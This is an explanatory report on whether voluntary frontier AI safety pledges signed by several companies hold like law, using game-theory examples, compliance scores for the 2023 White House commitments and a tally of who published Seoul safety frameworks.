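# Voluntary frontier AI commitments signed by many companies: do they hold like law or lapse like company policy?

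## What a shared pledge adds to a company's own policy, and what it lacks

Voluntary frontier AI commitments are public safety promises that competing AI developers make together, under no legal obligation. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though the wording varies between sets of promises. The practice took shape on 21 July 2023, when seven American companies made eight promises, covering areas such as testing, security and public reporting, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia went further in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Among other things, they promised to state in advance how much risk would be too much. On 29 September 2026,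 President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, which Trump called "morally binding", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Whether such promises hold matters to the debate over whether law can restrain AI companies. The companies have given up restrictions they once observed by choice, such as keeping powerful systems isolated, and some people conclude that legal restrictions will give way too. Others reply that law is different because a legislature binds all competitors at once and can punish those who disobey. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, took the second view when Trump announced the accord, saying that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the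 risks. Ee and O'Brien had been less sure about the 2023 pledge. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, they wrote that it might become either a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it, and that its force without new legislation was unclear.

Shared pledges are useful evidence because they fall between law and company policy. Rival companies sign the same text, much as one statute would cover them all, but nobody can fine a company for breaking the pledge.

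### Company policy, shared pledge and law

A unilateral default is a restriction that one company adopts and can drop on its own. In late September 2026, for example, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television the next day that the company was pacing its progress and sometimes chose not to train a model. The halt did not bind any rival, and OpenAI could reverse it.

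A binding rule is a legal duty that an authority can enforce by punishing breaches. It differs from a company's own policy in four ways. It also applies to competitors, so a company that obeys does not lose business to rivals that are free to ignore it. It is specific enough for a court to apply. Someone outside the company checks compliance. A breach brings a penalty from someone with the authority to impose it; bad publicity alone does not count. Because a company's own policy lacks all four features, an observer who sees one collapse cannot tell which feature would have saved it.

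A coordinated pledge is a single set of commitments that several competing companies sign, with no legal penalty for breach. It is coordinated because each company makes the same promises as its rivals and knows that they have made them. Any number of governments can be behind it. One government convened the White House pledge of 2023, which eight more companies joined that September (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023), and two governments announced the Seoul commitments.

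More pledges were made in 2026 than in the previous three years. India's government announced two commitments at its AI summit in February (Fortune, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). In August, leading developers met at the White House and agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the government review their frontier models (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" followed in September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to deadlines for it only in December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Heads of state and government signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) alongside companies. The latest text, whose publication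 the Ditchley Foundation announced in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), grew out of a meeting that King Charles III convened in Scotland.

| Date | Pledge | Companies | Main promises | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | 7, with 8 more on 12 September 2023 | Testing before release, protection of model weights, public reporting | White House; Akin Gump |
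| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 16 | A published safety framework with risk thresholds; no development or deployment if risks stay above them | UK and Republic of Korea governments |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Indian and global developers | Two core commitments | Fortune |
| August 2026 | US framework for government review | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the meeting | Government review of frontier models | Nolan |
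| 29 September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | 6 | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 | NPR; Stan |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Declaration | 9, beside 9 governments | Disclosure of known risks, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting | Government.nl |
| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | No official list of signatories in the announcement | Ten principles, among them human control and prudence at the frontier | Ditchley Foundation |

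It can be unclear even who has signed a pledge. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts ten companies and six countries in Paris, but the official text lists nine of each. The extra company is the Japanese firm Sakana AI. For the Dumfries principles, the Ditchley Foundation names firms whose people took part in the work, whereas *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse), citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. LaCasse adds that it is unclear how far the principles bind anyone.

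A shared pledge binds rival companies together, but only those that sign, whereas a statute covers every company within its scope. Microsoft and Amazon signed pledges in 2023 and 2024 but are not among the six companies in the September 2026 accord. Google and Meta signed that accord but, as Stanciuc notes, stayed out of the Paris one.

Shared pledges vary in how specific they are. The 2023 signatories promised to release model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only when they intended to, and Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the announcement gave no details on how the companies would decide. Ee and O'Brien also quote its definition of the models covered as those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, that leaves out a new model that only equals the best existing one. The Seoul wording closes this gap by covering models that "match or exceed"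 the most advanced. Seoul signatories also agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next AI summit, in France. A safety framework is a document saying which severe risks the company tests for, what level of risk is too high and what the company will do if a risk reaches that level. But the shared text leaves each of the sixteen companies to set its own threshold, the level at which it must add safeguards or halt.

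Vague terms also make checking harder. Tørstad and Wiborg write in *Commitment ambiguity and ambition in climate pledges* that ambiguous reports make it harder for countries to verify one another's efforts under the 2015 Paris Agreement, which lets governments choose their own climate targets. Checking the AI pledges depends largely on what the companies choose to show. The Seoul signatories promised to be open about how they carry out their commitments, except for sensitive commercial information. Under the September 2026 accord, the company hires the auditor. There is now a date for the hiring, but Stan reports that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. A pledge by definition carries no punishment, and LaCasse writes that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, would follow a missed deadline.

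### When a promise is enough

Economists who study climate treaties have long worked on this problem, since no world government can force states to cut emissions. In *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation*, Scott Barrett of Columbia University sorts international agreements by how they work. Many urge states to act in the common interest, some get the cooperating states to punish free riders, and a few coordinate what states do. A small example with invented numbers shows why coordination can succeed without punishment, while appeals to the common interest usually cannot.

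Suppose two companies both use a safeguard, such as a month of testing before each release. If both keep it, each earns 10. If both drop it, each earns 7, because customers trust both products less. If only one drops it, that company reaches the market first and earns 13, while the other earns 4. The table shows one company's earnings, depending on what its rival does, and adds two variations.

| The company's choice | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
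|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10 | 4 |
| Drop, no penalty | 13 | 7 |
| Drop, with a penalty of 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Drop, with a weaker temptation | 9 | 7 |

Without a penalty, a company gets 3 more by dropping the safeguard than by keeping it, in either column. Both companies therefore drop it and end with 7 each, although both would prefer the 10 each they would get if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A pledge doesn't change the payoffs. It may make each company more confident that its rival will keep the safeguard, but each still does better by dropping its own.

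If an authority charges 4 to any company that drops the safeguard, a lone dropper's payoff falls from 13 to 9, below the 10 it would earn by keeping it. Both companies keeping the safeguard is then stable, and each does better to keep it even if the other does not (4 against 3). In this example, the expected penalty, which is the charge multiplied by the chance of detection, must exceed 3. If the authority catches only half of all breaches, a charge of 4 is worth 2 on average and both companies drop the safeguard again; the charge would have to exceed 6. So a law with weak inspection can fail in the same way as a pledge. An authority may also be reluctant to use its penalty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, and warns that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack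 credibility and legitimacy.

In the last row there is no penalty, but a company that drops the safeguard alone earns only 9, perhaps because large customers refuse an untested model when a tested one is on sale. If a company expects its rival to keep the safeguard, it now does better to keep it too (10 against 9), but if it expects its rival to drop the safeguard, it still does better to drop it (7 against 4). This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each company believes the other will do.

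A company needs to be fairly confident that its rival will keep the safeguard before keeping it is the better choice. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to the rival doing so. Keeping then earns 10*q* + 4(1 − *q*) on average, and dropping earns 9*q* + 7(1 − *q*), so keeping is better when *q* is above three quarters. Two companies that each put the chance at one half will both drop the safeguard. If a joint signing raises the figure to nine tenths, both will keep it, even though the payoffs are the same and nobody has made a threat. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* reports a similar pattern in experiments with people playing such games, where cooperation is likely, especially when players can communicate and see what the others do.

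A shared pledge is harder to rely on when more companies sign it. Suppose a company needs all its rivals to keep the safeguard and thinks each one is 95 percent likely to do so, independently of the rest. With five rivals, as in the September 2026 accord, the chance that all of them keep it is about 77 percent, just above the threshold. With fifteen, as at Seoul, it is about 46 percent. This calculation is stricter than real markets, where one small firm's breach need not ruin the others. But a strong rival that hasn't signed would matter just as much as a signatory whose promise is unreliable.

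Nobody has published the AI companies' real payoffs, so we need evidence to tell which game they are in. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, Barrett describes both obstacles to climate cooperation: countries are tempted to free ride, and even a willing country may hold back without assurance that others will act. A pledge can provide that assurance, but the temptation remains unless something else reduces the gain from dropping out. *Earth stewardship* notes that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, did this partly by threatening to restrict trade with countries that stayed outside.

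Fear of a shared disaster can also help hold a pledge together. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports experiments in which players who feared crossing a dangerous threshold faced a coordination game and almost always avoided crossing it. This result held when players were uncertain how bad crossing would be, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay undermined it by turning the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. The AI companies seem closer to the second condition, since they would hardly need sixteen separate sets of thresholds if they agreed on where severe danger begins. The prospect of catastrophe therefore probably does less to hold them to a shared pledge than it first appears.

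Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested what happens when players promise contributions to a common goal and then face a review with no penalty attached. In slides summarising the results, Barrett (2016) reports that review led players to set higher targets and pledge more, but did not lead them to contribute more. Contributions did stay above the level that pure self-interest predicts. Laboratory players are not corporations, but the result is a good reason to look beyond how ambitious a pledge is and check what its signatories did afterwards.

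### Five tests of conduct

The two games lead to different expectations about behaviour, and an outsider can look for the differences without knowing anyone's profits.

1. Do signatories keep costly terms as well as cheap ones? A costly term is one that would make a company lose money, time or its lead over rivals. The 2023 promise to develop AI that helps address society's greatest challenges was cheap, since the companies were selling their products on that ground already. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be brought below the threshold, the stop clause, could cost a company its best product. In a prisoner's dilemma only the cheap terms survive, so a high score on those is weak evidence that a pledge works.

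2. Do signatories act alike? If the shared text guides them, companies that signed the same words should do roughly the same things. Where one publishes long test results and another publishes none, each is probably following its own policy, and the signature has added little. Likeness counts in a pledge's favour only if the companies are keeping the term. They can also be alike in dropping it.

3. Does one breach spread? In the coordination game each company keeps the safeguard only while it trusts the others, so a visible breach can pull confidence below the line and bring the rest down with it. With an adequate penalty in force, rivals carry on regardless. If they carry on where there is no penalty, either the term costs them little or they have reasons of their own to keep it.

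4. What happens to a company that breaches? The thing to look for is any consequence that changes the sum, such as lost customers or government contracts, or an authority that steps in. Breaches may be hard to see. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, on cooperation between organisations, counts lapses in quality control as betrayals alongside open opportunism. The equivalent here would be a safety test that a company runs too quickly to find much.

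5. Do companies rewrite the text when it starts to bind? No signatory can amend a joint text alone. But the Seoul commitments allow a company's approach to "evolve", provided that it explains the change in public, and the thresholds sit in documents that each company controls. A revision that comes just as a new model nears the old limit looks like a unilateral default at work. One that comes long before, or that makes the limit stricter, does not.

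### Three difficulties of inference

Companies that are already careful may be more likely to sign. Suppose that nine of ten signatories test their models for dangerous abilities, and only three of ten other developers do. If eight of the nine were testing before they signed, the pledge led at most one company to start. NPR reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the September 2026 accord in some form, or had promised them earlier. The remedy is to first compare a company's conduct before and after it signed, or its conduct on one term of the pledge with its conduct on another, and then compare it with companies that never signed.

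Companies may also comply to head off a law. The Biden administration announced the 2023 pledge together with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation, so the signatories knew what might follow if they fell short. In the example above, suppose that a company that drops the pledge alone thinks this would raise the chance of a strict statute by 20 percentage points, and that the statute would cost it 20. It then expects to lose 4 by dropping, the same as with the legal penalty, although no law exists. Compliance of this kind depends on the threat of a law, so it should weaken when the threat does. Signatories of the September 2026 accord could have read that threat as either weak or real. On the day of the accord, Trump promised that the government would not limit the development of AI, but the accord itself left open that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and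 regulations".

Later laws also make it harder to tell whether companies act because of a pledge. Once a statute requires a company to publish its safety framework, publication no longer shows that the company is keeping its word, and firms often start preparing well before a statute takes effect. The Paris signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so obeying the regulator is part of keeping their pledge. The clearest evidence therefore comes from the months before a law was in prospect, and from terms that no law has since covered.

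## The 2023 White House commitments: eight promises and how they were scored

The White House pledge of July 2023 is the oldest of the shared pledges, and outside researchers have scored every signatory on each promise. Their scores give a first indication of whether rivals that sign the same text behave alike afterward.

### Who signed, and what they promised

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed last, on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*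 (2024).

The full July text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

1. Attack their own new models as an adversary would, a practice known as red-teaming, with the help of independent experts. The tests should cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias.
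2. Share information about risks with one another and with governments, through a forum that they would set up or join.
3. Protect unreleased model weights by keeping them in a secure environment, restricting access to staff who need it and running a programme to detect insider threats.
4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses, either with new prizes or by extending their existing bug bounties (payments for finding software flaws) to AI systems.
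5. Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example through watermarks, and build tools to detect such content.
6. Publish a model report, also called a model card or system card, with each significant new model. It should cover the model's abilities, limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, and the results of safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, which includes strengthening safety teams, privacy and the protection of children.
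8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer, and support public education about the technology.

Promises about particular models cover only those that surpass the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 given as examples of models to beat. "Current" could mean as of July 2023, in which case the pledge covers nearly every flagship model the leading companies have released since, or as of a new model's release, in which case it covers only models that surpass everything already released.

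The September signatories agreed to a different threshold, under which the promises in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) apply to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. The change was sensible, since under the July wording Adobe or IBM could have signed and had no obligations for any model until it surpassed OpenAI's. But the drafters also softened the text. They made red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy law and existing contracts, and they required tests for the listed dangers only "where relevant" to the model. They also added a sentence to the preamble recognising that different companies have different responsibilities. Because the wording differs, the cleanest comparison is among the seven companies that signed in July.

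In both versions, the companies "intend" the promises to remain in effect until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. Neither version sets an end date or a procedure for leaving, or says who decides whether a regulation is similar enough. That question could have come up as early as October 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI that, in the White House's words, "built on" the commitments. The administration evidently did not think the order had replaced them, since it announced Apple's signature nine months later.

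### How the scoring works

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 AI ethics conference paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the most thorough check on the pledge. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the pledge, and scored all sixteen signatories on each one. A company passed an indicator only if its own public documents showed that it did what the phrase describes. Leaks, press reports, outside analyses and anything published after 31 December 2024 did not count. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship.

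Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though two people answering yes or no at random would agree on about half the items. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the pledge's vague wording. If two careful readers of the same documents differ on one item in four, a company can sincerely believe it is keeping a promise that its critics think it has broken.

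OpenAI's score on protecting model weights shows how the scoring works. This promise has three indicators, and Wang and colleagues explain each mark in the longer version of the study. OpenAI earned the first mark because it had described secure research environments that protect its weights. It earned the mark for restricting access because it had described an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. The researchers found nothing about a programme to detect insider threats, so they gave no third mark. OpenAI therefore scored two out of three, or 67 percent, on this promise, and the two marks count towards its total of 25 out of 30, or 83.3 percent.

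Anthropic also scores 67 percent on weights, but with a different pair of marks, earned for describing security measures for weights and an insider-risk programme. It lost the mark for restricting access because its safety framework discussed access controls without specifying that they applied to weights, and specifying this might have earned it full marks.

Every indicator counts equally in a company's total, so the promise on public reporting, which has seven indicators, counts three and a half times as much as the promise on rewards for outside reports, which has two. If the eight promises counted equally instead, the average for all companies would be 49 percent, about four points lower than the reported average.

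### The results

OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had been a signatory for only five months, came last with 13 percent (four marks out of 30). The published paper gives the average as 53.3 percent in its body and 54 percent in its abstract. The individual marks add up to 256 out of 480, which supports the lower figure.

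The averages for each promise, from the longer version by Wang and colleagues, differ even more than the company totals.

| Promise | Indicators | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |
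| Rewards for outside reports | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

The study's best-known result is that companies scored an average of 17 percent on securing model weights, with eleven at zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Salesforce and Stability AI. In the detailed marks, however, Palantir has three out of three, because the researchers knew of no frontier model it had developed and gave it the marks by default. That raises the average to 23 percent and leaves ten companies at zero. Excluding it gives 8 marks out of a possible 45, or 18 percent, so the finding depends little on how one counts Palantir. Of the companies that do build frontier models, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any marks, and only Anthropic earned one for detecting insider threats.

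Default marks also raise the average in the top row. Eight companies had no model that produces sound or images, and the researchers gave each of them the full four marks for labelling such content. The average among the eight that had one is still about 84 percent, and six of those eight sit on the steering committee of an industry coalition that sets labelling standards. But defaults supply half of Palantir's fourteen marks. The overall average falls to just under 50 percent if indicators that do not apply to a company are excluded instead of counted as kept.

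The score for rewarding outside reports, by contrast, is too low. The companies promised to set up new prizes *or* extend an existing bounty programme, but the researchers scored these options as two separate indicators. Eight companies did at least one of them, so by the wording of the promise the score should be 50 percent, not 34.

If companies keep only the easy promises when there is no penalty for breaking them, harder promises should score lower, and some do. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which is also good advertising, as Wang and colleagues note. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed red-teaming across all the dangers on the list. But the promise to help with society's greatest challenges, which looked like the easiest of the eight to keep, scores no better than red-teaming, and Anthropic, second overall, gets zero on it. The researchers marked this promise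 strictly. They gave Amazon no credit for its services to drug developers because those were commercial, and no company convinced them that it had helped citizens understand the technology. A low score may therefore mean that a promise was hard to keep, or that nobody at the company thought the subject worth writing up.

### Who scores well

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its six members have the six highest scores in the study, averaging 74.4 percent against 40.7 percent for the other ten signatories. Companies that signed the commitments in July also scored higher than those that signed in September, averaging 69.0 percent against 44.6 percent.

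These two patterns are nearly the same, because the July group consists of the Forum's six members and Inflection. Inflection scores 36.7 percent, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early does not by itself go with a high score. A head start of less than two months also cannot explain a gap of 24 points, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices fitted the promises better.

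Part of the members' lead comes from two indicators on which they earned credit largely by being members. One covers sharing information with other companies, and the other covers belonging to a forum that circulates information on risks. Without these two indicators, the members' lead narrows only slightly, to about 73 percent against 42 percent.

The pledge may have led to the Forum's creation. The companies had promised to set up or join a body of this kind, and four of them founded the Forum in the same month. It has since published technical reports meant partly to help members keep their voluntary commitments. But rival companies rarely set up a joint association within days, so the promise may have described a plan they already had.

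The seven July signatories allow a fairer test of whether a shared text makes companies act alike, because they all signed the same text on the same day. Their scores range from 37 to 83 percent. On red-teaming, the first promise in the text, OpenAI and Anthropic received full marks and Inflection received none. The September signatories' scores are closer together, from 37 to 53 percent, but mostly because none of them scored well.

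Some of this spread comes from applying the same commitments to very different businesses. Wang and colleagues question whether it made sense to ask companies that hardly develop models to add security for model weights, and they recommend tailoring commitments to each company's role. But most of the July signatories competed directly in building frontier models. We would expect this pattern if each company mostly followed its own policy and the pledge described what the more careful companies already did. The pledge may still have had a modest effect, since signing could have raised every company's score by ten points without changing the gaps between them.

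### What the marks can and cannot establish

A company that kept every promise but published nothing about it would score zero. Similarly, Salesforce earned no mark for the 19 internal red-teaming exercises it reported, because it did not show that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security.

Wang and colleagues concede that the companies promised publication only under the sixth commitment, on public reporting. This slightly understates what the companies promised, since the first commitment also has them disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. The researchers argue that the public may still fairly judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made the commitments with great publicity and have spoken in favour of transparency. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing too much about security could weaken it. But at least one company published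 something for every indicator on model weights, so they think the others could say more without harming themselves.

This is a good argument for demanding disclosure, but a company that discloses nothing may still be keeping its promise. Weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so it has strong commercial reasons to guard them whether or not it has signed anything. The 17 percent figure shows that the public cannot tell whether most signatories keep this promise. It is much weaker evidence that they leave their weights unprotected.

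Public reporting is different because companies promised to publish, so a failure to publish is a gap in conduct as well as in evidence. All sixteen companies described their models' abilities and fifteen listed unsuitable uses, but only five published safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers, and only five published adequate results from adversarial testing. The standard was again high. Nvidia published safety results for its flagship model but lost the mark because none of them concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The clause on scope may excuse other companies, since the July wording did not require a company to report on its best model if that model trailed the frontier.

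Scores can also be too high. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged that most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. The bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, left out jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, yet all three companies received the mark for including AI systems in their bounties. Transformer also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. OpenAI still received full marks for red-teaming because Wang and colleagues relied mainly on its report about a later model, o1, and did not use press accounts.

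The two assessments even disagree about what OpenAI's bounty programme covered. Transformer reported that it excluded problems with the models themselves, whereas Wang and colleagues credit OpenAI with including them. Companies' own accounts do not settle such questions. Meta counted its public documents about its models as fulfilling the promise to share information, while the researchers required more than what was already public. The pledge gave nobody the authority to decide who was right.

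The study cannot show how much of the companies' good conduct came from signing, because nobody scored them before July 2023. The researchers' automated searches went back to the beginning of that year, so a company could get credit for a step it took months before the pledge. The researchers also did not score any companies that hadn't signed. They could have used the same 30 indicators to score Mistral and xAI, which signed the Seoul commitments but not these. If the signers had done no better, that would have been strong evidence that the pledge did not work. Higher scores for the signers would not have proved that it did, because careful companies may be more likely to sign.

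Biden's executive order, which Wang and colleagues class as mandatory, was in force for most of the period, so companies may have done some of what they credit to the pledge because the order required it. They recommend that companies that sign future pledges report within about six months on what they have done for each promise, partly so that outsiders can see what each company changed because it signed.

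### After the change of administration

Before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that companies would feel less federal pressure to act in the public interest and that safety would lose priority. Wang and colleagues point out that Trump's rescission of Biden's executive order did not undo the commitments. By their own terms, they were to last until regulation replaced them, so rescinding the order could only prolong them. But the administration that had collected the promises was gone, and its announcements of them are now in an online archive marked "frozen in time".

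The scores stop three weeks before Trump took office, so they cannot show whether the companies' conduct changed afterwards. The search scripts and compiled sources are public, so another team could score the same companies again on the same indicators. If weaker federal pressure mattered, the new scores should be lower, especially on promises that no later law or pledge covers.

According to the watchdog group The Midas Project, Anthropic removed the 2023 commitments from its website in early 2025 (People of Color in Tech, *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*, 2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company still intended to honour them. Wang and colleagues had singled out Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments as a model for other companies because it matched each promise to what the company had done.

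That page still exists. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic describes internal and external red-teaming, bug bounties, strict controls on access to its models, and its participation in the Frontier Model Forum. It also lists courses for students and a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation, the kind of work for which it had received no marks at the end of 2024. The page cross-references each group of practices to related pledges, including the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct, but not to the 2023 White House commitments. It also describes a separate framework that Anthropic adopted in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Anthropic has kept the practices but no longer links them to the White House pledge, which suggests that they now rest on its own policy, other pledges and new law.

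## The 2024 Seoul commitments: who published a safety framework

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This promise is much easier to check than the White House pledge, for which researchers first had to decide what would count as keeping each promise. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, and twelve of them have published a framework.

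### What the companies promised

The text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced has eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes. Five concern risk management. In these, the companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, including before release, and to set thresholds for severe risks. They also promised to explain which safeguards would keep risks below those thresholds and what they would do if a model reached one, which is where the stop clause appears, and to keep investing in their ability to do all of this. Under accountability, they agreed to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work. Under transparency, they promised to report publicly on how they were carrying it out and to explain what part, if any, governments, academics and the public play in checking them.

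The commitments are most detailed on thresholds. A company should set them with advice from trusted parties, including its home government where appropriate. It should explain how it chose them and give specific examples of when a model would pose an intolerable risk. It may define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk or by the safeguards in place, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

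The signatories also affirmed a list of existing good practices that closely follows the eight White House promises, from red-teaming to helping address the world's greatest challenges. Seven of the sixteen original signatories had not signed the White House pledge, so the Seoul commitments extended that list to companies such as Mistral, Samsung and xAI.

Most of these promises can be kept to different degrees, and almost any company can say that it assesses risks and invests in safeguards. The promise to publish a framework by a given date is much closer to one that a company either keeps or breaks.

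### Who published one

Nine of the original signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the other seven as Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), Zhipu (China), and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, or TII (United Arab Emirates). Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025), three days before the deadline.

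The standard count comes from METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea of these safety frameworks in 2023. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve signatories with a framework and six without. It put IBM and Samsung in neither group. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts both as failures, for a total of eight.

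The table adds later information from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, and from the companies' own documents.

| Company | Country | First framework | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | September 2023, before Seoul | Version 3.4 in 2026 |
| OpenAI | US | 2023, before Seoul | Version 2, April 2025 |
| Google | US | 2024, before Seoul | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
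| Naver | South Korea | 2024, before the deadline | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| Amazon | US | By February 2025 | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| Cohere | Canada | By February 2025 | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| G42 | UAE | By February 2025 | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| Meta | US | By February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
| Microsoft | US | By February 2025 | On METR's list, December 2025 |
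| xAI | US | Draft on 10 February 2025; final version late, on 20 August 2025 | Rewritten in December 2025 and June 2026 |
| Magic | US | By March 2025 | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| Nvidia | US | By March 2025 | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| IBM | US | None; summary of AI governance | No framework, December 2025 |
| Samsung | South Korea | None; on-device AI framework | No framework for severe risks, December 2025 |
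| Inflection | US | None | None, December 2025 |
| Mistral | France | None | None, June 2026 |
| TII | UAE | None | None, December 2025 |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | China | None | None, June 2026 |
| MiniMax | China | None | None, December 2025 |
| 01.AI | China | None | None, December 2025 |

Apart from xAI, which finished its draft six months late, companies either published a framework around the deadline or did not publish one at all. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, within seven weeks of the deadline, and the number was still twelve in December.

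A law may also lead a company to write a framework that the public never sees. Mistral and IBM have signed the EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that use the code must give the EU's AI Office a framework, so Mistral may have written one for the regulator, but that would not meet its Seoul commitment to publish one.

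### xAI's draft

On the day of the deadline, xAI (2025) published a draft framework that it expected to apply to "future models not currently in development". On that wording, the draft did not cover any model the company was then building. xAI promised an updated version within three months, but Wiggers (2025) reported that it missed that deadline too. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025).

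xAI published the final version of its framework on 20 August 2025. Unusually, it set numerical limits. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The second limit is very lax, since a model could lie in 49 percent of cases and still pass. But anyone with the results could tell whether a model had met it, as the Seoul text requires.

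Law seems to have driven the two rewrites since then. xAI dated the first 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and said that it complied with that law. The two limits stayed the same, but xAI replaced its own definition of a catastrophe (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) with the law's stricter one, under which more than 50 deaths or serious injuries are enough.

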